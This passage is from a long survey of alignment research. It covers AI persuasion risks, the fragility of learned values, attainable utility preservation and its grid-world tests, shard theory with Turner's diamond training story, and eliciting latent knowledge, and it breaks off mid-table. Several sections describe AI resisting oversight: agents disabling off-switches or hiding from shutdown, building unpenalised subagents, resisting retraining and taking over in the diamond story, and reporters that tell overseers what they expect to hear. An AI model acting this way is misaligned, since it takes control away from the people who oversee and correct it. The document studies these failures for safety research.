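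Nobody has solved that general problem, and deferring to people doesn't avoid it. Another commenter warned that an AI would find loopholes in any handwritten list of checks. An AI that seeks permission also has a reason to word its question so that the answer is yes. Byrnes suggested that, instead of writing a question, the AI press a button that sends people a record of its internal state. They would inspect the record with tools for reading neural networks, which the proposal assumes would work.

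### Cases where asking may not help

Wei Dai, who writes on decision theory and AI safety, gave Shah several examples of how a helpful AI might still fail its user.

In one scenario, a friend sends the user a new moral argument that bears on a decision, and the user's AI can't tell whether a hostile AI has manipulated the friend. Shah suggested that the AI explain the danger and let the user decide. Dai replied that this fails unless the AI can tell good philosophy from philosophy designed to persuade. Incautious people would read such messages and be open to manipulation by whoever wrote them, while cautious people would discard them and be cut off from everyone else's moral thinking. Counterarguments from the user's AI might not help, since people can find bad counterarguments persuasive too. Shah hoped that the AI could at least recognise a one-sided case.

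In another example, a user asks for help in becoming more faithful to a religion or a cause, and the AI locks in the user's present values. Shah didn't think it would be terrible if a few people did this. Dai expected many people to do it, because groups reward displays of loyalty and people copy whatever earns status.

Dai also imagined an attacker who threatens to create a vast amount of simulated suffering unless the user hands over most of their resources. Shah said his claim had only ever been about failures that happen because an AI doesn't know what its user wants, as when an AI injects someone with heroin because it predicts they will then want more heroin. With the threat, everyone knows the outcome is bad, and the difficulty is how to respond. Dai answered that people are easier to threaten when they don't know what they value. Someone certain that happy lives can make up for suffering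 could keep the resources and use them to create enough happy lives to outweigh the suffering. Shah agreed that full knowledge of human values would protect people here in a way that a merely well-meaning AI would not.

They still disagreed about how much this matters. Shah very roughly guessed that misalignment was a hundred times more likely than AI persuasion to be an existential problem, while Dai put the ratio between one and five. Shah called his own numbers "very fake", and neither had data to settle the question. An AI can copy fruit without doing any moral philosophy, so Dai's cases don't make the strawberry task less safe. But they do suggest that people can't wait long after the first stage to work out their values, because other people's AIs may put pressure on those values first.

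### How accurate learned values have to be

Anyone who aims at human values directly needs to know how closely an agent's values must match them. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) studies this with a mathematical model. A function *f* gives the value of each possible state of the world to humans, and training gives the agent its own function, *g*. The designers can't guarantee that *g* equals *f*, but they can guarantee that it passes some test of similarity. The agent then optimises the world for *g* with power *k*. At *k* = 0 it changes nothing, and as *k* grows, the probability concentrates on the states where *g* is highest. The paper calls *g* catastrophic if unlimited optimisation always drives the expected value of *f* down to its lowest possible level.

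In the first model, the world has N states with values from 0 to 1, and *g* passes if it disagrees with *f* on at most a fraction β of the states. Suppose humans value some states more than others but consider none perfect (a value of 1). Then a catastrophic *g* can pass whenever β is at least 1/N, the fraction that allows a single disagreement. The only safe test therefore requires *g* to equal *f* exactly.

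In one illustration, two trains approach a junction with two switches. Humans value the four possible settings at 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0, the last being a crash. An agent that agrees about the first three settings but values the crash at 1 is wrong about only one state in four, yet it will choose the crash. With twenty switches there are more than a million settings, so even an error rate of one in a million would be too high.

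If humans do consider some states perfect, the test can be looser. A catastrophic *g* has to give every perfect state a lower value than *f* does and a terrible state a higher one, so with *m* perfect states the threshold rises to (*m* + 1)/N, provided that *f* takes at least three values. In a world of 1,000 states, 99 of them perfect, a catastrophic *g* can pass only if the test allows disagreement on at least a tenth of the states.

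In the second model, the states form a continuous range, and *g* may differ from *f* by more than a small tolerance only in a small part of it. A catastrophic *g* always exists, however strict the test. The proof constructs one by adding to *f* a spike that reaches 1 at the worst possible state and is thin enough that *g* still passes the test.

The third model assumes that the agent cares about everything humans care about and always prefers more of each good thing, but may trade them off at different rates than humans do. A restaurant agent might care about both the number of meals and customer satisfaction. It rejects any plan if another gives more of one without less of the other, but among the remaining plans it may pick one that sacrifices satisfaction completely. In general, some agent of this kind will leave humans with value η or less exactly when at least one of the remaining plans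 is worth η or less to them.

These results depend on unlimited optimisation, and they show only that bad functions exist. Cross and colleagues say that the spike isn't very natural and that they can't tell how likely training is to produce one. Trained networks tend to learn simple functions, which may make such spikes rare. The theorems therefore don't refute critics who think that learned values are less fragile than handwritten ones. They are a better argument against unlimited optimisation. Cross and colleagues suggest quantilizers, which choose at random from the best fraction of actions instead of always taking the best one. Given 1,000 plans and a fraction of 1 per cent, a quantilizer would pick one of the best ten at random. It would also be less dangerous than a maximiser to someone like Byrnes's Alice, who wants help rather than perfection.

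### Impact as a change in ability

A penalty on side effects is another way to restrain an agent whose goal may be wrong. The hope on Arbital is that "big impact" may be simple to define, even though "bad impact" is complicated because it depends on human values. An agent that avoids all big impacts, or checks them with its users, would avoid the bad ones too. Arbital's *Low impact* illustrates this with the sorcerer's apprentice, whose enchanted broomsticks multiply and keep pouring water into a cauldron that is already full. A low-impact agent would fill the cauldron and disturb as little else as possible.

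Simple measures of impact easily go wrong. An agent might freeze everything around it to prevent change, or alter people's brains so that they don't notice what it has done. Yudkowsky (2015), in *Safe impact measure*, asks for a measure that captures every change a human might care about, but doesn't raise so many false alarms that no plan counts as low-impact. Counting every change of any kind could meet the first requirement without any knowledge of human values. The second is harder to meet as well, because the measure has to exclude planetary orbits but still count deaths.

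A commenter on Arbital's list of problems suggests that people would reject plans with huge side effects and the agent would learn to avoid them, so no one would have to define low impact. A reply in the discussion of *Low impact* gives two reasons to study the idea directly. The first advanced AIs may be too limited for people to assume they will learn this, and low impact may have a core that people can understand.

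Turner looked for such a core and described the search in *Problem relaxation as a tactic*. By the spring of 2018 he had convinced himself that the problem had no clean solution. Even with a magic function that listed every side effect, the AI would have to decide which ones were its fault. If it blamed itself for all of them, it would try to stop people from breaking their own vases. If it blamed itself only for what was technically its fault, it could blackmail someone into breaking a vase.

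He then realised that he couldn't say what impact was. Assuming unlimited computing power didn't help, and neither did adding a perfect model of the world. Finally, he assumed that someone had written down the true utility function for human preferences, and the answer became almost obvious. A bad impact is a fall in how much of that utility the agent could still achieve. Nobody has such a function, so he instead penalised changes in the agent's ability to achieve many different goals. He called this method attainable utility preservation (AUP).

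Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, give the formula. The designers choose a main reward R and a set of auxiliary rewards R₁ to Rₙ, which can be random. Let Qᵢ(*s*, *a*) be the total reward of type *i* that the agent could collect if it took action *a* in situation *s* and pursued only that reward from then on. Rewards further in the future count for less. Writing ∅ for doing nothing, the penalty for an action is

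Penalty(*s*, *a*) = |Q₁(*s*, *a*) − Q₁(*s*, ∅)| + … + |Qₙ(*s*, *a*) − Qₙ(*s*, ∅)|,

and the agent maximises

R(*s*, *a*) − λ × Penalty(*s*, *a*) / Scale(*s*).

Scale(*s*) is usually the sum of the Qᵢ(*s*, ∅), so the penalty is measured relative to what the agent could achieve anyway. The designers set λ, and a larger λ makes the agent more cautious.

Suppose a factory robot can carry a part straight across the room, knocking over a vase and spilling some paint, or go the long way round. It has two auxiliary goals, one about vases and one about clean floors, and λ is 0.5.

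| | Do nothing | Straight across | Long way round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main reward | 0 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Attainable reward, vases | 10 | 4 | 9 |
| Attainable reward, clean floors | 10 | 8 | 10 |
| Penalty | 0 | 6 + 2 = 8 | 1 + 0 = 1 |
| Penalty divided by scale (20) | 0 | 0.4 | 0.05 |
| Final score | 0 | 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 | 0.9 − 0.025 = 0.875 |

With no penalty, the robot would go straight across, but here it goes the long way round. It would do the same whenever λ was above about 0.29 but not so large that doing nothing scored best.

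The formula also penalises gains in ability, even though nobody minds a robot becoming better at the right goal. A penalty on losses alone would let the robot hide from people who are about to switch it off, because hiding greatly increases what it can achieve compared with doing nothing.

### Tests on small grids and in SafeLife

Turner and colleagues tested AUP in five small grid worlds, each with one side effect to avoid. The agent had at most 20 steps and could move in four directions or do nothing. In the first world, an agent taking the direct route to the goal would push a crate into a corner for good. In the second, an agent taking the direct route would run into a person. In the third, the agent could disable its off-switch. In the fourth, it earned a reward for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt and had to avoid putting the vase back afterwards. In the fifth, it had to leave a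 moving pallet alone and let it reach a person.

The auxiliary rewards were random, and there were 30 by default. The experiments compared AUP with ordinary reinforcement learning, with altered versions of AUP, and with relative reachability, an earlier method that penalises an agent for making states of the world harder to reach. A tick means the agent got the best possible outcome.

| Agent | Crate | Person | Off-switch | Vase | Pallet |
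|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUP | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| Relative reachability | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✗ | ✓ |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ |
| AUP, no model of the world | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ |
| AUP, compares with the starting state | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✓ | ✗ |
| AUP, compares with never having acted | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✓ |
| AUP, penalises losses only | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ |

The failures explain some details of the formula. An agent that compares the world with its starting state is penalized even for changes it didn't cause, so it stops the pallet. An agent that compares the world with one where it never acted puts the vase back on the belt, because the vase would have broken in that world and the agent would otherwise keep being penalized for the difference. Standard AUP avoids both mistakes by comparing each action with what would happen if the agent did nothing from that step on.

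The version without a model disables its off-switch because it looks only one step ahead. Suppose an auxiliary goal gives a reward of 1 for every step the agent stays on. With the discount used in the experiment, staying on forever is worth 250. But an agent that waits for one step could still disable the switch on the next, so disabling it now seems to gain only 1. The full version uses its model to look several steps ahead. It predicts that the agent will be switched off if it does nothing and still running if it disables the switch, so disabling the switch gets a large penalty.

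Five random auxiliary rewards were enough to avoid the side effect in the crate world. If an agent's abilities to pursue different goals were unrelated, it should have needed an enormous number of rewards before one happened to resemble what the designers wanted. This is the best evidence for AUP's main assumption, that protecting the ability to pursue arbitrary goals tends to protect the ability to pursue the right one. AUP's better results than relative reachability are less impressive, because Turner and colleagues expected relative reachability to pass all five tests too if it used the same comparison and also penalised gains.

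Grid worlds are also tiny. *SafeLife* is a harder test based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die according to simple rules about their neighbours. It generates new boards at random, and a small disturbance can spread across a board. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019), which introduced the environment, warned that AUP needed more research before anyone could use it in large, changing worlds.

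*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020) tested AUP there. Learning how well an agent could pursue random goals would have taken far too much experience, so the experimenters used a single auxiliary reward. They let an agent explore at random, trained a network to compress each view of the board into one number, and used that number as the reward, though nobody had chosen it for its meaning. Turner's thesis reports that AUP worked in this setting with little overhead and without making the agent worse at its main task.

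This makes the assumption about related abilities more believable, but it doesn't remove every human choice. In both experiments, people designed a world with few objects, most of which mattered. A random reward over the squares of a small grid is likely to depend on where the crate is, but one over the positions of atoms might hardly depend on whether anyone is alive. At that scale, the designers would have to choose what the agent's model of the world represents, and they would probably choose things people care about.

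### What the penalty can miss

AUP measures only the agent's own abilities, which leaves a loophole. The agent could build a second machine to pursue the main goal without penalty. If the machine took orders, the agent could also use it for the auxiliary goals, and the formula would penalise that gain in ability. So the agent builds a machine that refuses most orders and keeps the agent's abilities at the level they would have had if the agent had done nothing. In the factory example, both attainable rewards stay at 10. The machine can smash every vase in the building, as long as it would supply the agent with new ones on request.

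The agent may incur a penalty while it builds the machine, but hardly any afterwards. Once the machine is running, it acts whether or not the agent does, so its effects appear on both sides of the comparison and cancel out. This problem couldn't arise in the grid worlds, because they contained nothing to build a second agent from. The designers could count the machine's abilities as the agent's own, but they would then need a general rule for recognising which machines to count.

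Arbital warns in general terms about AIs that hand a job to another AI, or approve of subagents that optimise harder than they do. Turner admits in *Problem relaxation as a tactic* that AUP has loopholes, though he thought they were neither obvious nor serious enough to make him start over.

One critic argued that every impact measure either depends on human values, fails to prevent some catastrophe, or stops the AI from doing anything useful. The reply was that critics should first describe a terrible outcome with low objective impact. The second machine may be such a case for AUP, but it exploits the way AUP measures ability and provides little evidence about whether the measure needs human values.

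AUP does fairly well on Armstrong's example. A change in orbits a billion years from now hardly affects what the agent can achieve, because distant rewards count for almost nothing. Killing everyone would probably affect it a great deal, since nobody would be left to interfere. AUP gets this comparison right without mentioning human life, but it does so by measuring power, which isn't the same as what people care about. Someone might never get over losing the only copies of their family photographs, yet burning them would hardly affect the agent's ability to achieve most goals.

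Turner already accepted losses of this kind in his first post on the method, *Towards a New Impact Measure*. He hoped for unaligned agents that do small bad things instead of big ones, which would contain an AI but wouldn't help anyone point it at good values. He listed reasons for pessimism that he either accepted or thought a reasonable critic might raise. One was that solving impact measurement wouldn't help with value alignment or bring about a good long-term future. He also expected competition to tempt developers to skip a safety measure that takes time and computing power.

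### Keeping part of the difficulty

Turner drew a general rule from how he found AUP. Under this rule, a researcher takes the simplest version of the problem that is still confusing, adds plenty of simplifying assumptions while leaving part of the difficulty in place, and then solves what remains.

He cites Yudkowsky's unbounded analysis as an example of the tactic, but assuming unlimited computing power didn't help with his own problem, because he was confused about what "impact" means. Assuming a known utility function helped because it removed the question of what humans value and left the question he was stuck on. If he had also assumed a function that scored every plan for its impact, there would have been nothing left to solve.

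In 2019 he used the tactic again to understand why agents with very different goals would all tend to seek power. He had made no progress on the general case, so he proved what he could about small worlds in which each action has only one possible result. This work led to the theorems in his thesis, which show that in many environments most reward functions have optimal policies that avoid being switched off. He later extended the theorems to agents that don't act optimally.

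The tactic fails when the question is badly posed. Turner's example is free will, which nobody can usefully relax before saying what the problem is. A commenter added that the skill is to alternate between asking whether an assumption would solve the problem and whether anyone can really make it. AUP is strong on the first question. On the second, it replaces the unknown utility function with a claim about how abilities are related, which has mostly been tested in artificial environments. Turner later rejected this way of choosing problems and started instead from people, who already care about things in the world.

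## People who value diamonds: must a problem start from minds that exist?

Turner had spent years on side-effect penalties and power-seeking before he changed his mind about how to choose problems. In 2022 he and Quintin Pope, another alignment researcher, proposed a stricter standard, under which a research direction deserves attention only if some evidence singles it out from the many other plausible ones a clever person could think of.

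They compare this to looking for a lost phone. A sensible owner starts with the places she has been since she last used it, even though it might be inside the piano. Picking out one of 1,000 equally likely places takes about 10 bits of information, because each bit halves the list and 2¹⁰ is 1,024. Someone who is already seriously considering the piano, with no evidence for it, has skipped most of the work of narrowing down the list.

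On this view, the diamond maximizer problem may have no compact solution, and solving it may not help with anything else, even though it sounds like an easier version of alignment. But some people do care about diamonds, so there must be a true explanation of how a brain that starts with no concept of diamonds comes to want them, and keeps wanting them after learning about their chemistry.

A thought experiment about aliens supports the same point. Suppose they had worked on alignment for centuries using only theory, and then found Earth. They would see billions of intelligent creatures who care about dogs, children and sometimes distant strangers, although nobody gave them a formal definition of a dog. It would be odd for the aliens to go back to their theorems without asking how these creatures come to care about such things. Turner says he learned from Pope to ask how people handle whatever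 part of alignment is worrying him.

His own earlier work does badly by this standard. He arrived at attainable utility preservation by relaxing the problem until an answer became obvious, and he had little reason to choose that answer besides its appeal. But the new standard rests on three claims: that evidence must come before effort, that the way people form values is the best evidence available, and that early advanced AIs will form values more as people do than as AIXI would. Someone could accept one of these claims without the others.

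### Does evidence have to come first?

Pope defends the first claim by arguing that a problem can stay unsolved because everyone working on it shares one or two wrong assumptions. His example is the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why nobody has seen any aliens. People proposed ingenious solutions for decades, until Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord showed that most of the paradox disappears if one properly accounts for uncertainty in the original estimate. In a case like this, years of failure are almost no evidence of how hard the problem is.

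He suspects that alignment research has two such assumptions. One is that human values come from a complicated and finely tuned process. The other is that inner misalignment, in which a system ends up with goals other than its reward, is always a fault to remove. People don't generally pursue the reward signals in their own brains for their own sake. If human values come from this mismatch between goals and reward, then researchers who try to eliminate it are ruling out the only process that has ever produced human values.

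The history of chess suggests some caution. People played chess well in 1836, so an explanation of how they did it existed, and Poe's readers could have studied the best players. But Shannon's program used almost nothing from such research. An explanation that is guaranteed to exist may still be long, or harder to find than some other solution. Evidence for an idea also often appears only after someone has worked on it for a while, as it did with MIRI's logical induction.

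Someone could also defend the diamond maximizer without evidence from existing minds, by arguing that building one is a special case of alignment. Turner denies this in *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem* (2022). He writes that the human counterpart of a pure diamond maximizer would be a perfect maximizer of human values, which he doesn't think people should try to build first. He would aim for an AI whose goals include really helping people. If that is enough, researchers could solve alignment and still have no idea how to build a diamond maximizer, so they would learn little about alignment from failing at the diamond problem.

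### People or evolution

Pessimists about alignment often prefer evolution as a precedent. Natural selection favoured people who left many descendants, yet people invented contraception. If so much selection for one thing produced creatures that care about other things, training an AI to care about people may also produce an AI that cares about something else.

Pope answers that evolution never acted on anyone's values directly. It shaped the brain's learning process and built-in reward circuitry, and each person then formed values over a lifetime. Once someone knows all about a person's learning process, reward circuitry and upbringing, evolutionary history doesn't help predict that person's values. A developer also chooses a learning process, a source of reward and training data, so a single human life is a closer comparison than evolution. It is also easier to study, because there are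 billions of lives and humans evolved only once. In an estimate he called "not very deeply considered", Pope gave human learning about 66 per cent of the weight and evolution 4 per cent. The rest went to other evidence, such as economics and existing machine learning.

Pope thinks the evidence from individual lives is fairly encouraging. Someone who grew up loving dogs rarely wants a future without any. Most people would also refuse to press a button that stimulated their reward circuitry as much as possible and killed everyone else. He considers this good news, because an AI that always pursued reward would take control of the reward signal as soon as it could.

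One commenter objected that reward circuitry hardly varies from person to person. People may come to love dogs only because evolution had already given them something like compassion, and developers would have to find an equivalent for AI through a search much like evolution's. Pope pointed to people born blind. They get none of the built-in rewards that depend on sight, and their brains use the visual cortex for other things, but they still develop human values. Because blindness was such a handicap, evolution is unlikely to have produced a specific adaptation for it. This is good evidence that value formation can still work after large changes to the reward system, but blindness leaves intact the social rewards that the objection is about. Sociopaths may be a better test, because their reward circuitry may differ from other people's, as another participant in the discussion suggested, and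 their values certainly seem to.

Even the evolutionary record is open to dispute. In the discussion under Nate Soares's *Contra shard theory in the context of the diamond maximizer* (2022), a commenter asked whether humans will stop having children as they become smarter and more powerful. Another replied that they partly have, since richer and better educated people tend to have fewer children, and some keep pets instead. A further reply countered that most people in rich countries still aren't giving up on children, whereas MIRI claims that an AI trained to care about humans would almost certainly not care about them at all.

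The dispute depends partly on how long the drift goes on. If each generation is two-thirds the size of the one before, less than 2 per cent of the population is left after ten generations. Similarly, one commenter imagined an AI that keeps 95 per cent of its goals each time it improves itself. After 100 rounds, it would have about 0.6 per cent of them left (0.95¹⁰⁰). Nobody knows whether goals erode like this, but a system could generalise well at every step and still end up with very different goals.

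### Kindness between unequals

Another objection is that people may be kind to one another mainly because they have roughly equal power. Most people need help from others and have reason to fear angering them. A superhuman AI would need nobody, so decent behaviour among people would be poor evidence of how it would behave. One commenter thought catastrophe more likely than not if a single person received absolute power, superhuman intelligence and the ability to modify themselves further.

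One reply is that researchers could learn from people how a brain comes to care about anything outside itself, even if they would never trust a person with unlimited power. The pioneers of flight could likewise learn from birds without needing a bird that could carry passengers. This seems right, but mistakes would be harder to detect in an AI. An engineer who had copied the wrong feature of a wing would find out by testing a model glider, while researchers have no equally easy way to find out that an AI's kindness depended on its being weak.

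Another reply is that some people are much kinder than average, and that finding them takes little selection. Choosing the kindest of 1,000 people takes only about 10 bits of selection, the same as in the search for the phone. If that person would stay kind when given enormous power, then a little selection on ordinary human variation is enough, and developers can vary an AI's training far more than that. But the 10 bits measure how rare such people are, not how easy it is to recognise or build one, and someone who selects by behaviour may choose a person who is only acting kind.

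Pope also argued that even if 300 million people would use unlimited power to wipe out humanity, a figure he thought far too high, more than 95 per cent of people would not. He would call an alignment method promising if it had that success rate over billions of trials on human-level AIs. But nobody has had unlimited power, so his figure for people is a guess about what they would do, not the result of trials.

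Turner and Pope are studying how human values form, and that process could be much simpler than the values it produces. This may answer people who accept the argument so far but still find human values too messy to learn from.

### More like a person than like AIXI

Half of the third claim is true almost by definition, because AIXI follows an explicit formula for scoring plans and a trained network doesn't. Developers also train networks on huge amounts of human-produced material. Pope added that GPT-3 was bad at multiplication, as people are, even though it didn't evolve on the savanna as they did. He took this as a sign that the way people learn is less unusual than many researchers assume.

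But a learner can be unlike AIXI without being much like a person, and shared weaknesses at arithmetic don't tell us much about motives. Turner accepts that AIs will have different inductive biases, the built-in leanings that decide which of several possible lessons a learner takes from its experience. One critic suggested that an AI might be more like another evolved species, with its own messy instincts, and pointed out what humans have done to the forests. The same critic noted that human illustrators take pride in their work, while image generators produce beautiful pictures apparently without feeling any. Someone who had predicted pride from the quality of the pictures would have been wrong.

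### A training story for an AI that makes diamonds

Turner wrote *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem* after someone remarked that he was more specific about the flaws in other plans than about alternatives. It tells a detailed story in which ordinary training methods produce an AI that makes many diamonds. The story counts as a success even if the AI kills everyone, because the only test is whether the AI ends up caring about diamonds. Turner thought language models were a more likely route to powerful AI, but he was more comfortable reasoning about reinforcement learning.

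The developers first train a large network to predict text, images and other data, including extra data about diamonds, so that it learns a concept of diamond among others. They then train it to imitate people moving around in simulations, some of whom walk up to diamonds because they want them. Finally, they have it control a robot.

Next, the robot gets a reward whenever it approaches a diamond. The network can already represent that a diamond is nearby, so a small change is enough to make it move toward one. Turner calls this crude tendency the beginning of a diamond *shard*. In shard theory, his and Pope's account of how values form, a shard is an influence on decisions that is strengthened by past rewards and activated by certain situations. For example, someone who wants pretzels only when a bag of them is nearby has a pretzel shard.

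The robot could instead learn to approach gems, shiny things or objects in general. To prevent this, the developers swap in other objects and penalise the robot for going near them. The table shows what the robot would do under each rule.

| Object | Result of approaching | "Go to diamonds" | "Go to gems" | "Go to shiny things" | "Go to objects" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond | reward | approaches | approaches | approaches | approaches |
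| Sapphire | penalty | stays away | approaches | approaches | approaches |
| Shiny white object | penalty | stays away | stays away | approaches | approaches |
| Five chairs | penalty | stays away | stays away | stays away | approaches |

Only the first of these rules avoids every penalty, though "go to things that look like diamonds" might too. Turner suggests using interpretability tools, which examine a network's internal workings, to find scenes that only its diamond concept can tell apart. He also wants to do this early, because a cleverer AI that cared about shiny things might stay away from sapphires just to stop training from changing it. At this stage the robot acts almost by reflex and knows nothing about its training, so it can't pretend in this way.

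Nobody in the story defines diamond. Clear examples of diamonds attract the robot more strongly than doubtful ones, and Turner expects a smarter AI with the same shard to steer toward futures full of clear examples. He avoids ontology identification because the goal uses a concept the network has learned for itself, and the developers never have to find carbon atoms in its model of the world.

The developers offer the AI gambles to stop it from settling for a few diamonds. They penalize it for taking two diamonds for certain and reward it for taking a 50 per cent chance of five. The gamble is worth 0.5 × 5 = 2.5 diamonds on average, so the AI learns to prefer the larger expected number, at least in situations like these.

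The tasks then become harder, from simulated chess to real mazes. The AI also develops shards for winning games, gaining power and, more weakly, pleasing people and getting reward. But the diamond shard grows most, because every success ends with a diamond. Decisions based on the diamond concept keep working, so there is little pressure to replace it with a stranger one.

Eventually the AI learns to predict its own behaviour, because what it will see next depends on what it does. It realises that more training could change what it wants. It rejects any plan that would make it care less about diamonds, because that would lead to fewer diamonds. It now has its own alignment problem, since its power-seeking shard might take over or a successor might turn out differently. Turner thinks the AI is better placed than people to solve this problem, because it can read and edit its own network, test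 changes on copies and return to an earlier version if something goes wrong.

The AI then takes over the world and settles its internal conflicts. Suppose one shard makes it stop to look at a nearby diamond, so it misses a chance to acquire 100 distant ones. If it had collected the 100 first, it could still have looked at the nearby one afterwards, and both shards would have done better. Turner expects the shards to make bargains like this until the AI has a single stable utility function that gives diamonds a lot of weight.

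Turner's open questions include whether shard theory is broadly right, whether the diamond concept and shard will form, and whether the shard will survive once the AI understands itself. An AI that thinks it is a robot may also discover that it is running on a server farm, and it isn't clear what being near a diamond would then mean to it. Researchers can study how the concept and the shard form in present-day networks. Turner cites a finding that image classifiers of different designs learn their examples in much the same order, which suggests that the early training of small networks may resemble that of large ones. Keeping the shard through self-reflection would need a better theory of how values develop.

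A commenter pointed out that the story depends on early learning shaping later learning, and doubted that this holds for very large networks. Each training step changes a large network only slightly, and it may strengthen every tendency that fits the data instead of building on those that formed first. If so, the diamond shard would not displace competing tendencies just because it formed early. The commenter was unsure, partly because developers usually train larger networks on more data, which could restore the effect.

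Another commenter proposed training a million such AIs with slightly different rewards, some for diamonds and others for bananas or chairs, to see which values result. The worry was that any apparent improvement might only be better lying, so the experiment would need reliable interpretability tools.

### Soares's objections

*Contra shard theory in the context of the diamond maximizer* makes three objections to the story. The first is that training on diamonds produces an unintelligent robot that heads for diamonds. To make it intelligent, the developers have to give it tasks that require thought, and those tasks reward other things, such as understanding the world or using memory efficiently. The resulting goals needn't have much to do with diamonds. Turner replied that his mazes and chess games do require thought. He had already accepted that other shards would form, and he only needs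 the diamond shard to be strong.

Soares also expected the robot to pick up related goals, such as a liking for glittering things, stones cut in a certain style, or being close to diamonds. Turner asked why these would replace a diamond goal rather than exist alongside it. He agreed that the diamond shard might fail to form properly and called this one of the main ways the story could go wrong, but he thought fairly simple measures would plausibly prevent it.

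The third objection is that an AI's motives may change when it reflects on them. Soares notes that many people could not kill a hundred thousand others one by one but could drop a nuclear bomb. Someone who notices this might decide to care more about distant people, or less about those nearby. A person may also greatly enjoy mocking a rival group while feeling slightly uneasy about it, and nobody can tell from the strength of the two feelings which will win. The outcome depends on how the mind resolves such conflicts, and Soares saw no reason to expect that an AI would still want diamonds after resolving its own.

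Turner answered that an AI whose decisions depend mainly on diamonds would not adopt a utility function that leads to fewer diamonds. He thought shards mostly lose out when they directly oppose stronger ones. A diamond shard and a staple shard compete for materials but could divide them, perhaps by using different comets. He still considered the worry plausible.

The reply works only if the diamond shard is in charge when the bargaining starts. One commenter expected the shards most closely tied to planning and reflection to win, such as those for seeking power or doing science. The others would be like the urge to eat ice cream on sight, which a reflective person plans around without treating ice cream as a moral good. Turner has agreed elsewhere that shard theory has a substantial gap between simple reflexes and agents that reflect and bargain. This is the least secure part of his account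 and the part that matters most for a superhuman AI.

Soares's last point was that MIRI wanted to learn how to point a mind at a target, not just to produce some diamonds. It had asked for an AI that definitely optimises for one simple thing because anyone who could specify that would have learned how. Turner's recipe amounts to training an AI around diamonds and hoping that some care for diamonds survives, so Soares thought it wouldn't teach anyone how to point a mind at a target, even if it worked.

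Turner accepted the distinction but objected to the choice of problem. In December 2022 he added a note to his story saying he was not trying to get a diamond maximizer, because an agent that settles on a single quantity like diamonds seemed to him unnatural and extremely hard to produce. In his reply to Soares, he wrote that MIRI "should not have chosen this as a subproblem". He also thought that assuming unlimited computing power leads researchers to picture an agent that searches every possible plan for the highest score, a design he considers basically impossible to align. As for insight, he compared his recipe to the advice to use deep learning for computer vision, which is good advice even though it doesn't explain how the resulting networks recognise a cat.

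The comparison helps Turner less than it might, because people followed the advice about vision and could check that it worked, while he has a plausible story but no trained AI. He and Soares were also answering different questions, so Turner's story can't show that the original problem is solvable, and the difficulty of that problem isn't evidence against his story.

Pope thought that an AI would probably avoid the worst futures if even a fairly small share of its values were directed at helping people. A critic replied that people evolved to like sweetness because it indicated calories, and then invented aspartame. Similarly, a powerful AI that had learned to help humans might replace them with something easier to help. Diamonds don't raise this difficulty in the same way, because nobody minds which diamonds the AI ends up with.

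### Byrnes and human social instincts

Steven Byrnes has taken the study of how people form values further toward designing an AI. In *My AGI safety research* (2025), he describes preparing for a future kind of AI that learns roughly as the human cortex does. He guesses that systems like language models will stop improving before they can run the world without people, though he concedes they had not yet stopped. The programmers of a brain-like AI would have to write its reward function, and he thinks the obvious choices would produce an AI that schemes against people once it is capable enough.

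One of his two plans is to work out how human social instincts, such as compassion and the drive to follow norms, operate in the brain, and then write something similar into the AI's reward function. He supports this with another existence argument, that people have these instincts and at least a few people turn out wise and kind. He adds that if humans can build a system that leads to a good future, sufficiently human-like AIs should be able to as well, and if humans can't, the outlook is bad anyway.

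The other plan is to give the AI desirable goals at some point in its training and hope that they last as it learns and thinks of new options. This is close to Turner's diamond story, and Byrnes has similar doubts about it. He worries about what will happen to the goals as the AI's concepts change, and he is uneasy about a motivation system so unlike any that has existed. He came to see the two plans as points on a spectrum of possible plans, and he disliked all of them.

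His results so far are mostly about people. By the start of 2025 he had published a sketch of how social instincts might work. That year he divided the output of a proposed brain circuit for compassion and spite into four kinds of reward, each with its own effects on everyday life. He also thought he had made progress on how an AI trained by reward could avoid becoming a ruthless optimiser. He wrote that he didn't yet know what would happen if someone gave an AI something like human social instincts.

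Byrnes found the neuroscience much easier than applying it to alignment, partly because there are already many experiments on brains and none on brain-like AIs. This is a difficulty for the evidence-first standard, because the evidence used to justify studying people is mostly about people, and there is little evidence for predicting what a machine would do.

Byrnes's biggest worry about using social instincts is the old objection about equal power. These instincts may have good effects only in someone who thinks at human speed and lives in a human society where no one person dominates, and these conditions may have to last for as long as the AI runs. He doubts that developers can arrange anything like this for an AI. The birds-and-aircraft reply doesn't help much here, because he already accepts that human minds are worth studying and is asking whether the mechanism would still work in a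 machine.

For 2026 he planned to find out what an AI with such instincts would do, and to outline reward functions and training environments or make progress toward proving that no solution exists. His revised introductory series now makes reward function design a research priority alongside the work on social instincts, according to the Effective Altruism Forum's automatic summary of *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”*.

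## Eliciting latent knowledge: the worst case and the hardest part

Turner and Byrnes both ask how an AI could come to care about the right things. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that Paul Christiano founded, asked how people could find out what an AI knows, regardless of what it cares about.

In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. The AI operates the vault's machinery and can predict what the camera will show after any series of actions. People look at the predicted footage and approve the plans that end with the diamond in place. But a thief could put a screen showing the diamond in front of the camera and take the real one, and the footage would look perfect. An AI that predicts such footage accurately has probably modelled the thief and the screen, so in some sense it knows that the diamond is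 gone. The problem of eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is to train the AI to report what it knows, including facts that people can't check for themselves.

The obvious method is to add a "reporter" to the network, a part that answers questions, and train it on cases where people know the answer. But at least two rules fit those cases. The reporter could check the AI's model of the world and say whether the diamond is there, or it could predict what a person watching the footage would believe and say that. ARC calls the second kind of reporter a human simulator.

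| Situation | Footage shows | Person's label | Honest reporter | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
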